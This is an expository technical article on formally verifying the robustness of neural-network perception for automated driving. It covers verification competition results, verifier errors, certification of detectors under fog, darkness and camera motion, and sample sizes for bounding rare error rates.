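Teams compare their verifiers each year at VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 cases. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

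α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 2,279 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT followed with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726.

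The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks and image size | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Cut-down YOLOv2, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Three binary networks, 0.9–1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters, 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | Two networks, about 70,000 parameters each, 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
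| CIFAR-100 | Two networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters, 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters, 64 × 64 | 200 | 139 | 38 |

The three traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and two of them classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. The 45 test cases use three images per network and allow each pixel value to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. No tool proved for any case that the classification stays the same, and in at least 36 cases an allowed change is known to alter it. The sample is small, but it shows that high accuracy implies little about robustness.

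α,β-CROWN solved every case for VGG-16, which has by far the most parameters, but some of those cases allow only a single pixel to change. The number of ReLUs that a change can make unstable matters more than the size of the network. Another benchmark, based on a YOLO detector for traffic signs, lets only two input numbers vary, and four tools solved all 39 cases. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image. All six of its cases had counterexamples, so it is no evidence that the tools can complete a proof at that size.

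The YOLO results show the value of splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 8 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 66.

The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the cases. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify, so the success rates would be higher without this filtering. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

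### When the verifier is wrong

Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's team traces its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received no points on a text benchmark despite 963 correct answers, because another 86 counted as wrong.

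These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, with more serious errors, false proofs, which could put an unsafe network on the road. The totals can also miss false proofs, because the organisers normally detect one only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other tool. Since the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, the absence of penalties on these cases is weak evidence that the proofs are correct.

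One benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 cases and received its only penalty on the other. Rounding also creates doubt, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the car's computer rounds every result. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore not apply to the program that runs in the car.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers, the programs that issue robustness guarantees. It presents a certifier that has been formally proved correct. The competition's organisers have a related long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs. Until that happens, an assessor should ask for results from two independently written verifiers and for the smallest margin each one proved.

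### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be provably robust. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains one method, which computes interval bounds during training. For each training image, the method finds the lowest possible difference between the logit of the true class and every other logit. The training objective then penalises the network as if those worst cases had occurred. This pushes the worst-case differences above zero and keeps the intervals narrow, so later verification takes less work.

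Training with this worst-case penalty lowers ordinary accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained six networks with a method that combines the penalty with ordinary training on attacked images. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

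| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

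In the first row, the two accuracies differ by 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 of those points, so for at least 10.9% of all images, the network is right but a change of 2/255 can make it wrong. The timeouts also make comparisons between networks uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but if all its timeouts were robust cases, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, higher than the standard network could reach.

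These networks are among the best of their kind, but they misclassify one unaltered image in six, which is far from accurate enough for use in a car. Deployed detectors also work with much larger images. The YOLO benchmark has 8,112 input values per image, whereas recent experiments with detectors for road scenes and runways used 1024 × 1024 pixels, or 3.1 million values. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels high to 52 would reduce the distant pedestrian in the braking example from 70 pixels to fewer than 4.

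### Many boxes and duplicate removal

Even at 52 × 52 pixels, the cut-down YOLOv2 produces five boxes in each of 13 × 13 cells, or 845 in total. For every altered image, the property requires at least one box to still predict the same object with confidence above a set threshold. A counterexample must therefore make all suitable boxes fail at once. To rule this out, the verifier has to consider many outputs together, while a proof for a classifier needs only the gap between the top class and every other class.

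The benchmark applies this property to the raw output, before non-maximum suppression. Suppression is difficult to verify because a tiny change in two scores can reverse their order and change which box survives. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of the YOLO family, reports that suppression still loses valid boxes in crowds. Even if a pedestrian's box provably keeps a score of at least 0.6, suppression can remove it in favour of an overlapping box that scores 0.8. The 66 proofs therefore do not guarantee that the object reaches the tracker.

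Detectors without suppression, such as DETR and the default branch of YOLO26, avoid this problem. But DETR uses a transformer, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases undecided even on the competition's transformers, which have only about 70,000 parameters each.

Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when the image changes. If the margin can change by at most L for each unit of change in the image, then with a margin of m, no image change smaller than m / L can alter the class. *LipSSD* (2026) builds such limits into most of the layers of the SSD detector. On KITTI, an attack on the box positions reduced mean average precision from 79.8% to 27.5% for ordinary SSD, but only from 76.8% to 70.4% for the constrained version. On runway images, ordinary SSD fell from 95.1% to 1.6%, and the constrained version from 94.8% to 20.3%. These results come from particular attacks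 and are not proofs, so a stronger attack could do more damage. According to the paper, researchers have used such limits to certify classification and segmentation, which labels every pixel, but not yet object detection.

### Bounding the overlap of boxes

A detector also predicts a box around each object. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) proved lower limits on the IoU between the predicted box and a runway. An ordinary verifier first finds an interval for each edge of the predicted box. Their method then finds the lowest IoU of any box whose edges lie within those intervals.

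The second step can go wrong in the same way as the two-input example. Take the true box around the distant pedestrian, 30 pixels wide and 70 high, and suppose every predicted edge stays within 3 pixels of the true one. Bounding each part of the IoU formula separately combines the smallest possible intersection, 24 × 64 = 1,536, with the largest possible predicted box, 36 × 76 = 2,736:

1,536 / (2,100 + 2,736 − 1,536) = 0.47

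This is below the usual limit of 0.5, but no single box is both that small and that large. Cohen and colleagues showed that the IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The smallest of these is the worst, with an IoU of 0.73.

The method was tested on 40 synthetic images of an airport in Reykjavík, with a small network that takes a 256 × 256 pixel image and outputs one bounding box. The table shows the share of images for which the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN for the first step.

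| Largest change per pixel value | Each part bounded separately | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

With interval bounds in the first step, neither version proved anything. The exact method is a clear improvement, but the image changes it covers are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness level, less than an ordinary image file can record. The network did better when all pixels brightened by the same amount, and 66.7% of images were proven at 0.008, about two brightness levels. In one landing sequence, the network's bounding box was unstable while the aircraft was far away.

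Cohen and colleagues compared their results with another team's proofs for the next stage of a landing system, the network that locates the runway's corners inside the detected box. The box detector tolerated noise of 0.0002 on all test images, but the corner network tolerated only 0.00000001, so the combined guarantee could be no stronger than that. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies several predicted points on an aircraft together instead of one at a time. It proved fewer cases when the points had to be more accurate, and it did worse when the changes covered part of the aircraft instead of only the background.

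A general verifier for current detectors would have to combine these pieces. Cohen and colleagues left duplicate removal and standard YOLO networks to future work.

### Properties that mention the confidence score

A robust top class is not enough for a system that discards detections below a score threshold. The pedestrian's class may stay the same while the score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the detection disappears. Verifiers can handle this requirement because the sigmoid function always rises with its logit z:

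score ≥ τ exactly when z ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The verifier has to prove that z stays at or above 0 for a threshold of 0.5, and at or above 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. Platt scaling only moves this limit. With the earlier values a = 0.58 and b = 0.29, a corrected score of at least 0.5 requires z ≥ −0.5. Engineers should therefore set the threshold on the corrected scores before running the verifier, or the proof will use the wrong limit.

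*veriFIRE* (2026) applies properties of this kind to an industrial wildfire detector. One requires the network's output to rise with the strength of the fire's signal. Another requires the output to stay above the detection threshold for every combination of blur width and intensity in a specified range. Such properties are closer to what a user needs than an unchanged class, since a stronger fire should never be harder to detect. However, they do not show that the score is calibrated. A detector that gave every object a score of 0.99 would pass the threshold test, however often it was wrong.

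### From one image to the next

A common objection is that a proof about one image does not extend to others, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen concede that there is no guarantee for images outside the verified set. They measured the distances between MNIST test images, which show handwritten digits. Even the two most similar images differed by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so no two perturbation sets overlap when ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, is below 0.165. The proofs then cover only separate regions around the test images, and nearly all possible images lie outside those regions.

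Even within a single drive, such as the braking example, a proof for one of the 40 camera images does not cover the other 39. The car moves 1.4 m between one image and the next, so the pedestrian's outline grows and shifts. Pixels along its edge can change from dark coat to bright background, a difference far larger than 2/255.

One reply is to treat the verified images as a sample. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are independent, a certified accuracy of 66.04% has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points. The next image from the same source has at least about a 65% chance of being correctly classified and robust. This is useful for comparing two networks, but the result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, and it depends on representative data just as conformal prediction does. Verifying enough images also takes time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduced the time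 by grouping images that the network processes similarly and verifying each group together from an intermediate layer onward. On small networks, this cut the average analysis from 13 hours to 5.

For large networks, some tools replace proof with sampling. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a mode based on conformal prediction because exact analysis can become intractable as the number of unstable ReLUs grows. This mode gives a probabilistic guarantee, so an assessor who reads that a network is "verified" should ask which mode produced the result.

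A stronger reply is to try to certify every image while the system is running. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* does this for networks trained to limit how quickly their outputs change. The program does the slow analysis of the network once, then only has to compare each new image's margin with that limit. The car needs a safe response whenever certification fails, which could be often. Even on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy was wrong or lacked a proof for a third of the images.

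Such a certificate also starts from the image the camera delivers. If darkness has already hidden the pedestrian, the network may classify that part of the road as background with a large margin, and the certificate will correctly show that small changes would not alter this classification. To cover darkness, the perturbation set has to include the change from a clear view to a dark one, which is much larger than 2/255 but far more regular than independent noise in every pixel.

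## Extending proofs to fog, darkness and camera movement

Before a verifier can prove anything about fog or darkness, someone has to describe them as a set of images. Sets that let every pixel value change by up to ε are unsuitable. At night, a white shirt's brightness might drop from 0.8 to 0.1, so a set that includes the night scene needs an ε of at least 0.7. But once ε reaches 0.5, the set around every image contains the same plain grey picture, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Every network assigns that picture a single class, so none can be robust for both an image of a pedestrian and an image of a car.

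Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, note that a set of images large enough to contain a night scene also contains images that no camera could take. Researchers therefore look for sets in which a few numbers, such as a camera angle or the strength of the fog, determine every pixel. The equations for camera angles come from geometry. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that changes in weather often have no simple equations, so researchers learn the changes from data or render them in a simulator.

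### Brightness, contrast and pasted objects

Brightness and contrast need only one number each:

brightness: x′ = x + b

contrast: x′ = (1 + c) · x

Values beyond black or white stay at the limit. The proofs for uniform brightening by Cohen and colleagues, described earlier, were of this kind.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* builds such sets as a convex hull, which contains every weighted average of an original image X₀ and n altered copies:

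X = w₀·X₀ + w₁·X₁ + … + wₙ·Xₙ, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1

For brightness, the altered copies are one lighter and one darker image. The network in this study locates 23 points on a parked aircraft, and the proof requires these locations to be accurate enough to calculate the aircraft's position. The largest changes tested were two levels out of 255 in brightness and 1% in contrast.

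The same construction can add people and vehicles to the scene. With one object pasted beside the aircraft, the method proved 99.5% of 200 cases, in about 12 seconds each. With four altered copies, each with an object covering part of the aircraft, it proved 51.6% of 126 cases and took nearly four minutes each. Random testing found no failure in any of those 126 cases, so loose bounds probably explain many of the cases it could not prove. The hull is also an odd way to describe a person near an aircraft, because it includes half-transparent people but leaves out the same person standing one step further to the left.

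### Moving the camera

When a camera moves, the image of a flat surface changes by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the standard formula:

H = K · (R − t·nᵀ / d) · K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation, t the shift in position, n the direction the surface faces and d its distance. For each pixel of the new image, the inverse of H gives the matching point in the original, and the method interpolates between the pixels around that point. As the camera turns, each pixel's value follows a curve. The method fits straight lines above and below sampled points on this curve, calculates how fast the curve can change, and moves the lines outwards far enough that the curve cannot cross them between samples. An ordinary verifier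 can use these lines as its input.

For camera rotations of up to 5°, Durand and colleagues proved between 7 and 69% of cases on CIFAR-10, depending on the axis. Rolling the camera was easiest to prove, probably because it only rotates the picture, which is common in training. Turning it sideways or tilting it up and down was much harder. On handwritten digits, the share proved for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. These test images have no known camera, so the team had to choose a focal length. The angles are therefore better for comparing networks than as physical tolerances.

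For the traffic-sign networks from the verification competition, they proved nothing in any direction, and 178 attempts ran out of time. The attempts took 89 minutes on average. Results were little better for a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible. Even for camera movements far smaller than those of a landing aircraft, they found proofs for 16% of images when the camera could shift by 10 cm and for 1% when it could rotate by 1°.

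The formula suits traffic signs, road markings and runways because they are flat. It fails for a pedestrian standing in front of houses, because the pedestrian's outline grows faster than the houses as the camera moves forward. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the mapping is correct for any scene. A proof could therefore cover the slight tilt of a camera when a car brakes, but not the car's approach to a pedestrian.

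For scenes with depth, researchers use a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points measured in three dimensions. Software projects the points onto the image from many camera positions and records which point is in front at each pixel. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* divides the camera's movement finely enough to bound every pixel value between one position and the next, and passes the bounds to a verifier.

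The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition comes from this work. Its networks sort indoor images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for 6, but Ladner and colleagues give camera movements of only 0.01 mm and 0.00025° as examples of what the benchmark covers. The car in the braking example moves 1.4 m between images, 140,000 times as far as 0.01 mm. The Cityscapes camera has a focal length of roughly 2,300 pixels, so turning it by 0.00025° would shift the picture by a hundredth of a pixel. The benchmark also gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so a counterexample may combine pixel values that no single camera position would produce.

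Randomized smoothing can cover larger movements, but with a statistical guarantee. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common class. *TSS* (2020) applies this to transformations such as shifting an image sideways. Suppose the random shifts have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the most common class gets at least a share p₁ of the votes, and every other class gets at most p₂. The winning class then stays the same for any shift smaller than:

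(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function

With σ at 5 pixels and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the result tolerates shifts of up to 6.4 pixels. Sampling only estimates the shares, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and it applies to the vote, not to the network alone. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of about 80% for camera movement, using 30% of the projected images. For small movements, the exact method needs less computation. In a car, smoothing would also multiply the computation for every camera image, because the network has to classify all the copies.

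### Learned image generators

Another approach trains a network to produce the altered images. In Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, the generator G receives a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns the same scene with, for example, more or less fog. The perturbation set is:

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

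Two more networks supply μ(x) and σ(x), the typical value and the spread of these numbers for the image. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network with z as its input. Most generators end in sigmoid functions, one for each pixel value, which are difficult to handle because they are curved everywhere. The method encloses each curve between two straight lines and searches for a counterexample. If the counterexample lies off the true curve, the method adds a bent line that excludes it and searches again.

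The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images Wu and colleagues proved for three values of δ.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For fog, the average time rose from 34 seconds to more than four minutes. A δ of 0.5 has no equivalent in metres of visibility, and because σ(x) differs between images, the same δ can mean light fog in one image and thicker fog in another. The fog was also artificial, added to the training images by software.

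The competition's distribution-shift benchmark uses the same construction with slanted handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another benchmark, which is closer to driving, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the estimate stays close to the requested distance in 8 of 21 cases, and found counterexamples in 12. In those 12, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

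Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that engineers can inspect a counterexample to find out which network failed. Such inspection helps only when a proof fails. If the generator never produces thick fog, the proof becomes easier, and no counterexample shows that thick fog is missing.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also uses learned variation, adding random changes for smoothing only along directions that a model has learned from real images. In a test of labelling every pixel in face images, it certified correct labels for 84% of pixels at a noise level of 0.5, compared with 27% when noise was added in all directions. But the two guarantees cover different sets of images, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the network withstands more of the same change.

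### Steering through simulated fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues use neither equations nor a learned generator. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or with low sun. Then they blend the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

A single number, the strength s, now determines the whole image.

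Each of their networks takes a small camera image and returns a steering angle rather than a class label. A separate controller keeps the car at 32 km/h. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road, they trained one network on clear images and another on all four conditions. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

The safety limit comes from the lane width. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on either side. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δ (in radians) for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by:

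y = v² · T² · Δ / (2L)

At 8.94 m/s, with a wheelbase of 3.005 m and a T of 1.85 s, the car reaches the edge of the lane when Δ is 0.84°. Ghalan and colleagues chose this T by checking when cars on the highway began to leave the lane, and kept it for the arterial road. The arterial road is therefore the better test, because agreement on the highway is partly a result of the fit.

The verifier examines one camera position for every 1.6 seconds of driving, 133 in all on the arterial road. At each position, it uses linear bounds to calculate how far any strength can move the steering from its value in the clear image. It divides the range of strengths into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight. The proof succeeds if the average deviation over the route stays within 0.84° to either side, even when the strength differs from one position to the next. Verification takes a few minutes on a graphics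 processor, about as long as driving one case in the simulator.

The table shows the largest distance from the lane centre over three laps and whether the proof succeeded. The clear column has no proofs because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition.

| Road and training images | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
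| Highway, all four | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all four | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

The proofs and the drives agree in 10 of 12 cases, and no network that left its lane received a proof.

The verifier also showed which strength was worst. For the arterial network trained on clear images, the average steering error in fog was 0.69 times the limit at full strength but 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A check of the rendered conditions alone would have passed both cases. The verdicts were right, but the cars drove in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated error was within the limit. The errors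 at intermediate strengths therefore don't explain why the cars left the lane, although Ghalan and colleagues present them as the explanation. Drives at strengths of 0.41 and 0.60 would show whether the predicted failures are real, but the team leaves these to later work.

In the two cases where the car drove safely without a proof, the error stays within the limit if the fog or darkness has the same strength along the whole road. Some patterns of varying strength raise it to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The verifier found these specific patterns, so a tighter bound would not produce a proof. The set of allowed patterns is too large, since fog can be patchy but daylight does not turn into night and back every 14 m. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would make the set more realistic.

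The averaging also creates the opposite risk, that a large error at one position goes undetected. A steering error of 8.4° at one of the 133 positions is ten times the limit but adds only 0.08 times the limit to the average. If that error lasts 1.6 seconds, the formula gives a sideways drift of 5 m. Ghalan and colleagues tried judging each network by its worst position instead, but this rejected networks that drove safely. The limit also allows the disturbance to use all of the 0.668 m, although the arterial networks already drift by about 0.4 m in clear weather. With low sun, the network trained on all four conditions received a proof and still drifted to the edge of its lane. The proof therefore concerns an average steering angle, and the only evidence linking that average to staying in the lane comes from the simulated drives.

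### What would change for a classifier

The blend works for a classifier without modification. The verifier would have to prove that the margin between "pedestrian" and every other class stays above zero at all strengths. For a detector, it would also have to prove that the score stays above the threshold. Because only one number varies, this may be feasible even for fairly large networks, as it was for the competition's traffic-sign detector with two varying inputs.

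Averaging along the route would no longer make sense, because a large margin in one image cannot make up for a missed pedestrian in another. A limit on missed images, which depends on the tracker and the brakes, would have to replace the lane width. Fog at full strength may hide the pedestrian completely, and then no proof should succeed. A more useful result would be the greatest strength up to which the proof holds at each distance. Engineers would also have to render pedestrians with different clothing, postures and backgrounds, whereas for a steering network they need to render only the road.

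Image size is another obstacle. The highway networks take images of 84 × 28 pixels, too few to show a pedestrian 60 m away in any detail.

### Whether the set contains real fog

Before they settled on rendered images, Ghalan and colleagues tried Koschmieder's law, a standard formula for fog:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the colour of an object in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's density. The formula reproduced CARLA's fog well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Because a set can closely resemble the rendered images but affect the network differently, the team made the network's response part of the test.

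Rendered fog was compared only with the simulator, so it has not passed this test against real fog. The team considered a collection of real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but the photographs come from separate drives, so the camera position and traffic differ as well as the weather. Rain was unsuitable even in the simulator, because its drops change at random and two fixed images cannot represent them.

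Even if both end images are realistic, the blends between them may not be. Suppose real fog follows Koschmieder's law, and the full-strength image has a density of 0.05 per metre. Objects 20 m away keep 37% of their contrast and objects 60 m away keep 5%. Blending this image equally with the clear one gives 68% at 20 m and 52% at 60 m, but a lighter fog that leaves 68% at 20 m would leave only 32% at 60 m. The blend therefore makes a pedestrian 60 m away much easier to see than real fog would. A proof for every blend strength from 0 to 1 would not cover the lighter fog. Rendering several densities and blending only between neighbouring ones would reduce this error.

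A learned generator has a similar gap, because a real altered image may not exactly match any image it can produce. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that if training goes well enough, the real image will, with high probability, lie within a small distance of one the generator can produce. A proof could cover that distance by letting every pixel of the generated image vary slightly, but this brings back the thousands of independent changes that the generator was meant to avoid.

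An assessor can check the set of modelled images without a verifier. This requires real photographs in fog that were not used to build the set, each paired with a clear photograph from the same position, such as from a fixed camera. For each foggy photograph, the assessor finds the closest image in the set and compares the detector's scores on the two. If the pedestrian scores 0.4 in the photograph and 0.8 in the modelled image, a proof over the modelled images is no evidence that the car will detect people in fog.

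## Estimating rare error rates by sampling

We can estimate how often a classifier errs on the road from a large enough random sample of test images, but we cannot prove it, because nobody can describe in advance every image a car will encounter. Conformal prediction uses such samples to choose a threshold or margin. Here the detector and its threshold are already fixed, and we use the sample only to measure the error rate. Suppose the safety case allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 images that contain one.

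### Zero errors in n tests

If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor can reject every p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest rate that remains is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent tests without an error. The same formula gives the 299 sequences that Patel and Jung needed for a 1% limit.

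If k errors occur, the exact binomial bound is the value of p for which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

Σᵢ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, where i runs from 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n

| Errors found | Upper bound on the rate | Tests needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 63,000 |
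| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 170,000 |

A detector that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the shortest test, which allows no errors in 30,000 images. A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 passes 74% of the time. The assessor also has to fix the number of test images beforehand, because adding images until the result looks good raises the risk of a wrong approval above 5%.

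Testing several versions of a detector raises that risk too. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies rules for restoring images in industrial inspection, calculates that if each of five rules has a 10% risk of wrongly passing, the risk of choosing one that wrongly passed can be as high as 50%. Remedies include fixing one version in advance, testing the chosen version on fresh data and dividing the permitted risk among the versions. If a total risk of 5% is divided equally among five detectors, each must pass at 99% confidence, which takes about 46,000 error-free tests instead of 30,000.

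### Images from the same encounter

Consecutive images of one pedestrian are not independent tests. If they come in runs of m images and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same run, the standard formula for the effective sample size is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

At 10 images a second, 2.8 seconds of driving produce a run of 28 images. When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.9 means roughly that if the detector misses the pedestrian in one image, it has a 90% chance of also missing the pedestrian in any other image of the run. The divisor is then 1 + 27 × 0.9 = 25.3, so 30,000 images are equivalent to about 1,190 independent ones. If the detector makes no errors on them, the team can bound the error rate at about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. To reach the original target, the team would need about 760,000 images from 27,000 encounters.

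The effective sample size is an approximation based on an estimated correlation. It is safer to count each encounter's run of images as one test. The 30,000 images contain 1,071 runs, and if none has an error, then with 95% confidence at most 0.28% of runs contain one. Since the runs are equally long, the same limit applies to the share of wrong images.

Either calculation requires a record of which images belong together. *SafeRestore* assumes independent images but notes that its public dataset doesn't identify which images come from the same wafer or production lot, so nobody can check the assumption. For driving data, the record should include the drive, the place and, where possible, the person.

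### Wrong labels set a floor

If annotators mislabel 1 in 1,000 images, a perfect detector would appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 tests, and the bound would be about 1 in 740. More tests would bring the bound closer to 1 in 1,000 but never below it, so the team could not demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with these labels.

Checking every disagreement between detector and label by hand removes most of these apparent errors. It does not reveal a person in dark clothing whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked. If a share u of all pedestrians is missing from the labels, the team can claim only that:

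true miss rate ≤ miss rate on labelled pedestrians + u

The 3/n rule also applies to u. The team could split the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000 evenly between the detector and the labels. It would then need 60,000 independent tests without a miss, plus a more careful second search that finds 60,000 pedestrians, all of them already labeled. Each bound has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined claim holds with 90% confidence.

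### From a vehicle target to a sensor requirement

Requirements for a whole vehicle are usually stated per hour and are much stricter. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on validating perception for automated driving, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) consider a hypothetical limit of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, the figure civil aviation uses for catastrophic failures. Their Bayesian calculation, which combines the test data with a prior assumption about the rate, requires at least 2 billion hours without an accident, while the 3/n rule requires 3 billion. Either would take a thousand cars, driving day and night, more than 200 years.

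They therefore propose testing each sensor separately. A failure of perception, planning or actuation can each cause an accident, so the vehicle's failure rate is at most about the sum of the three. Within perception, several sensors watch the same area, and the system passes an object to the planner only if enough of them report it. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, the calculation for a perception target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is as follows:

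1. Assume that an error matters only if it lasts at least 0.5 seconds, roughly the time a tracker takes to confirm an object. The target then allows an error probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per half-second.
2. Both a missed object and a phantom now require two sensors to fail together. If the sensors fail independently with probability q, this happens with probability of about 3q². Setting 3q² to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ gives a q of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.
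3. Convert q back to a rate. Each sensor may make about 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour, or one in 650 hours.

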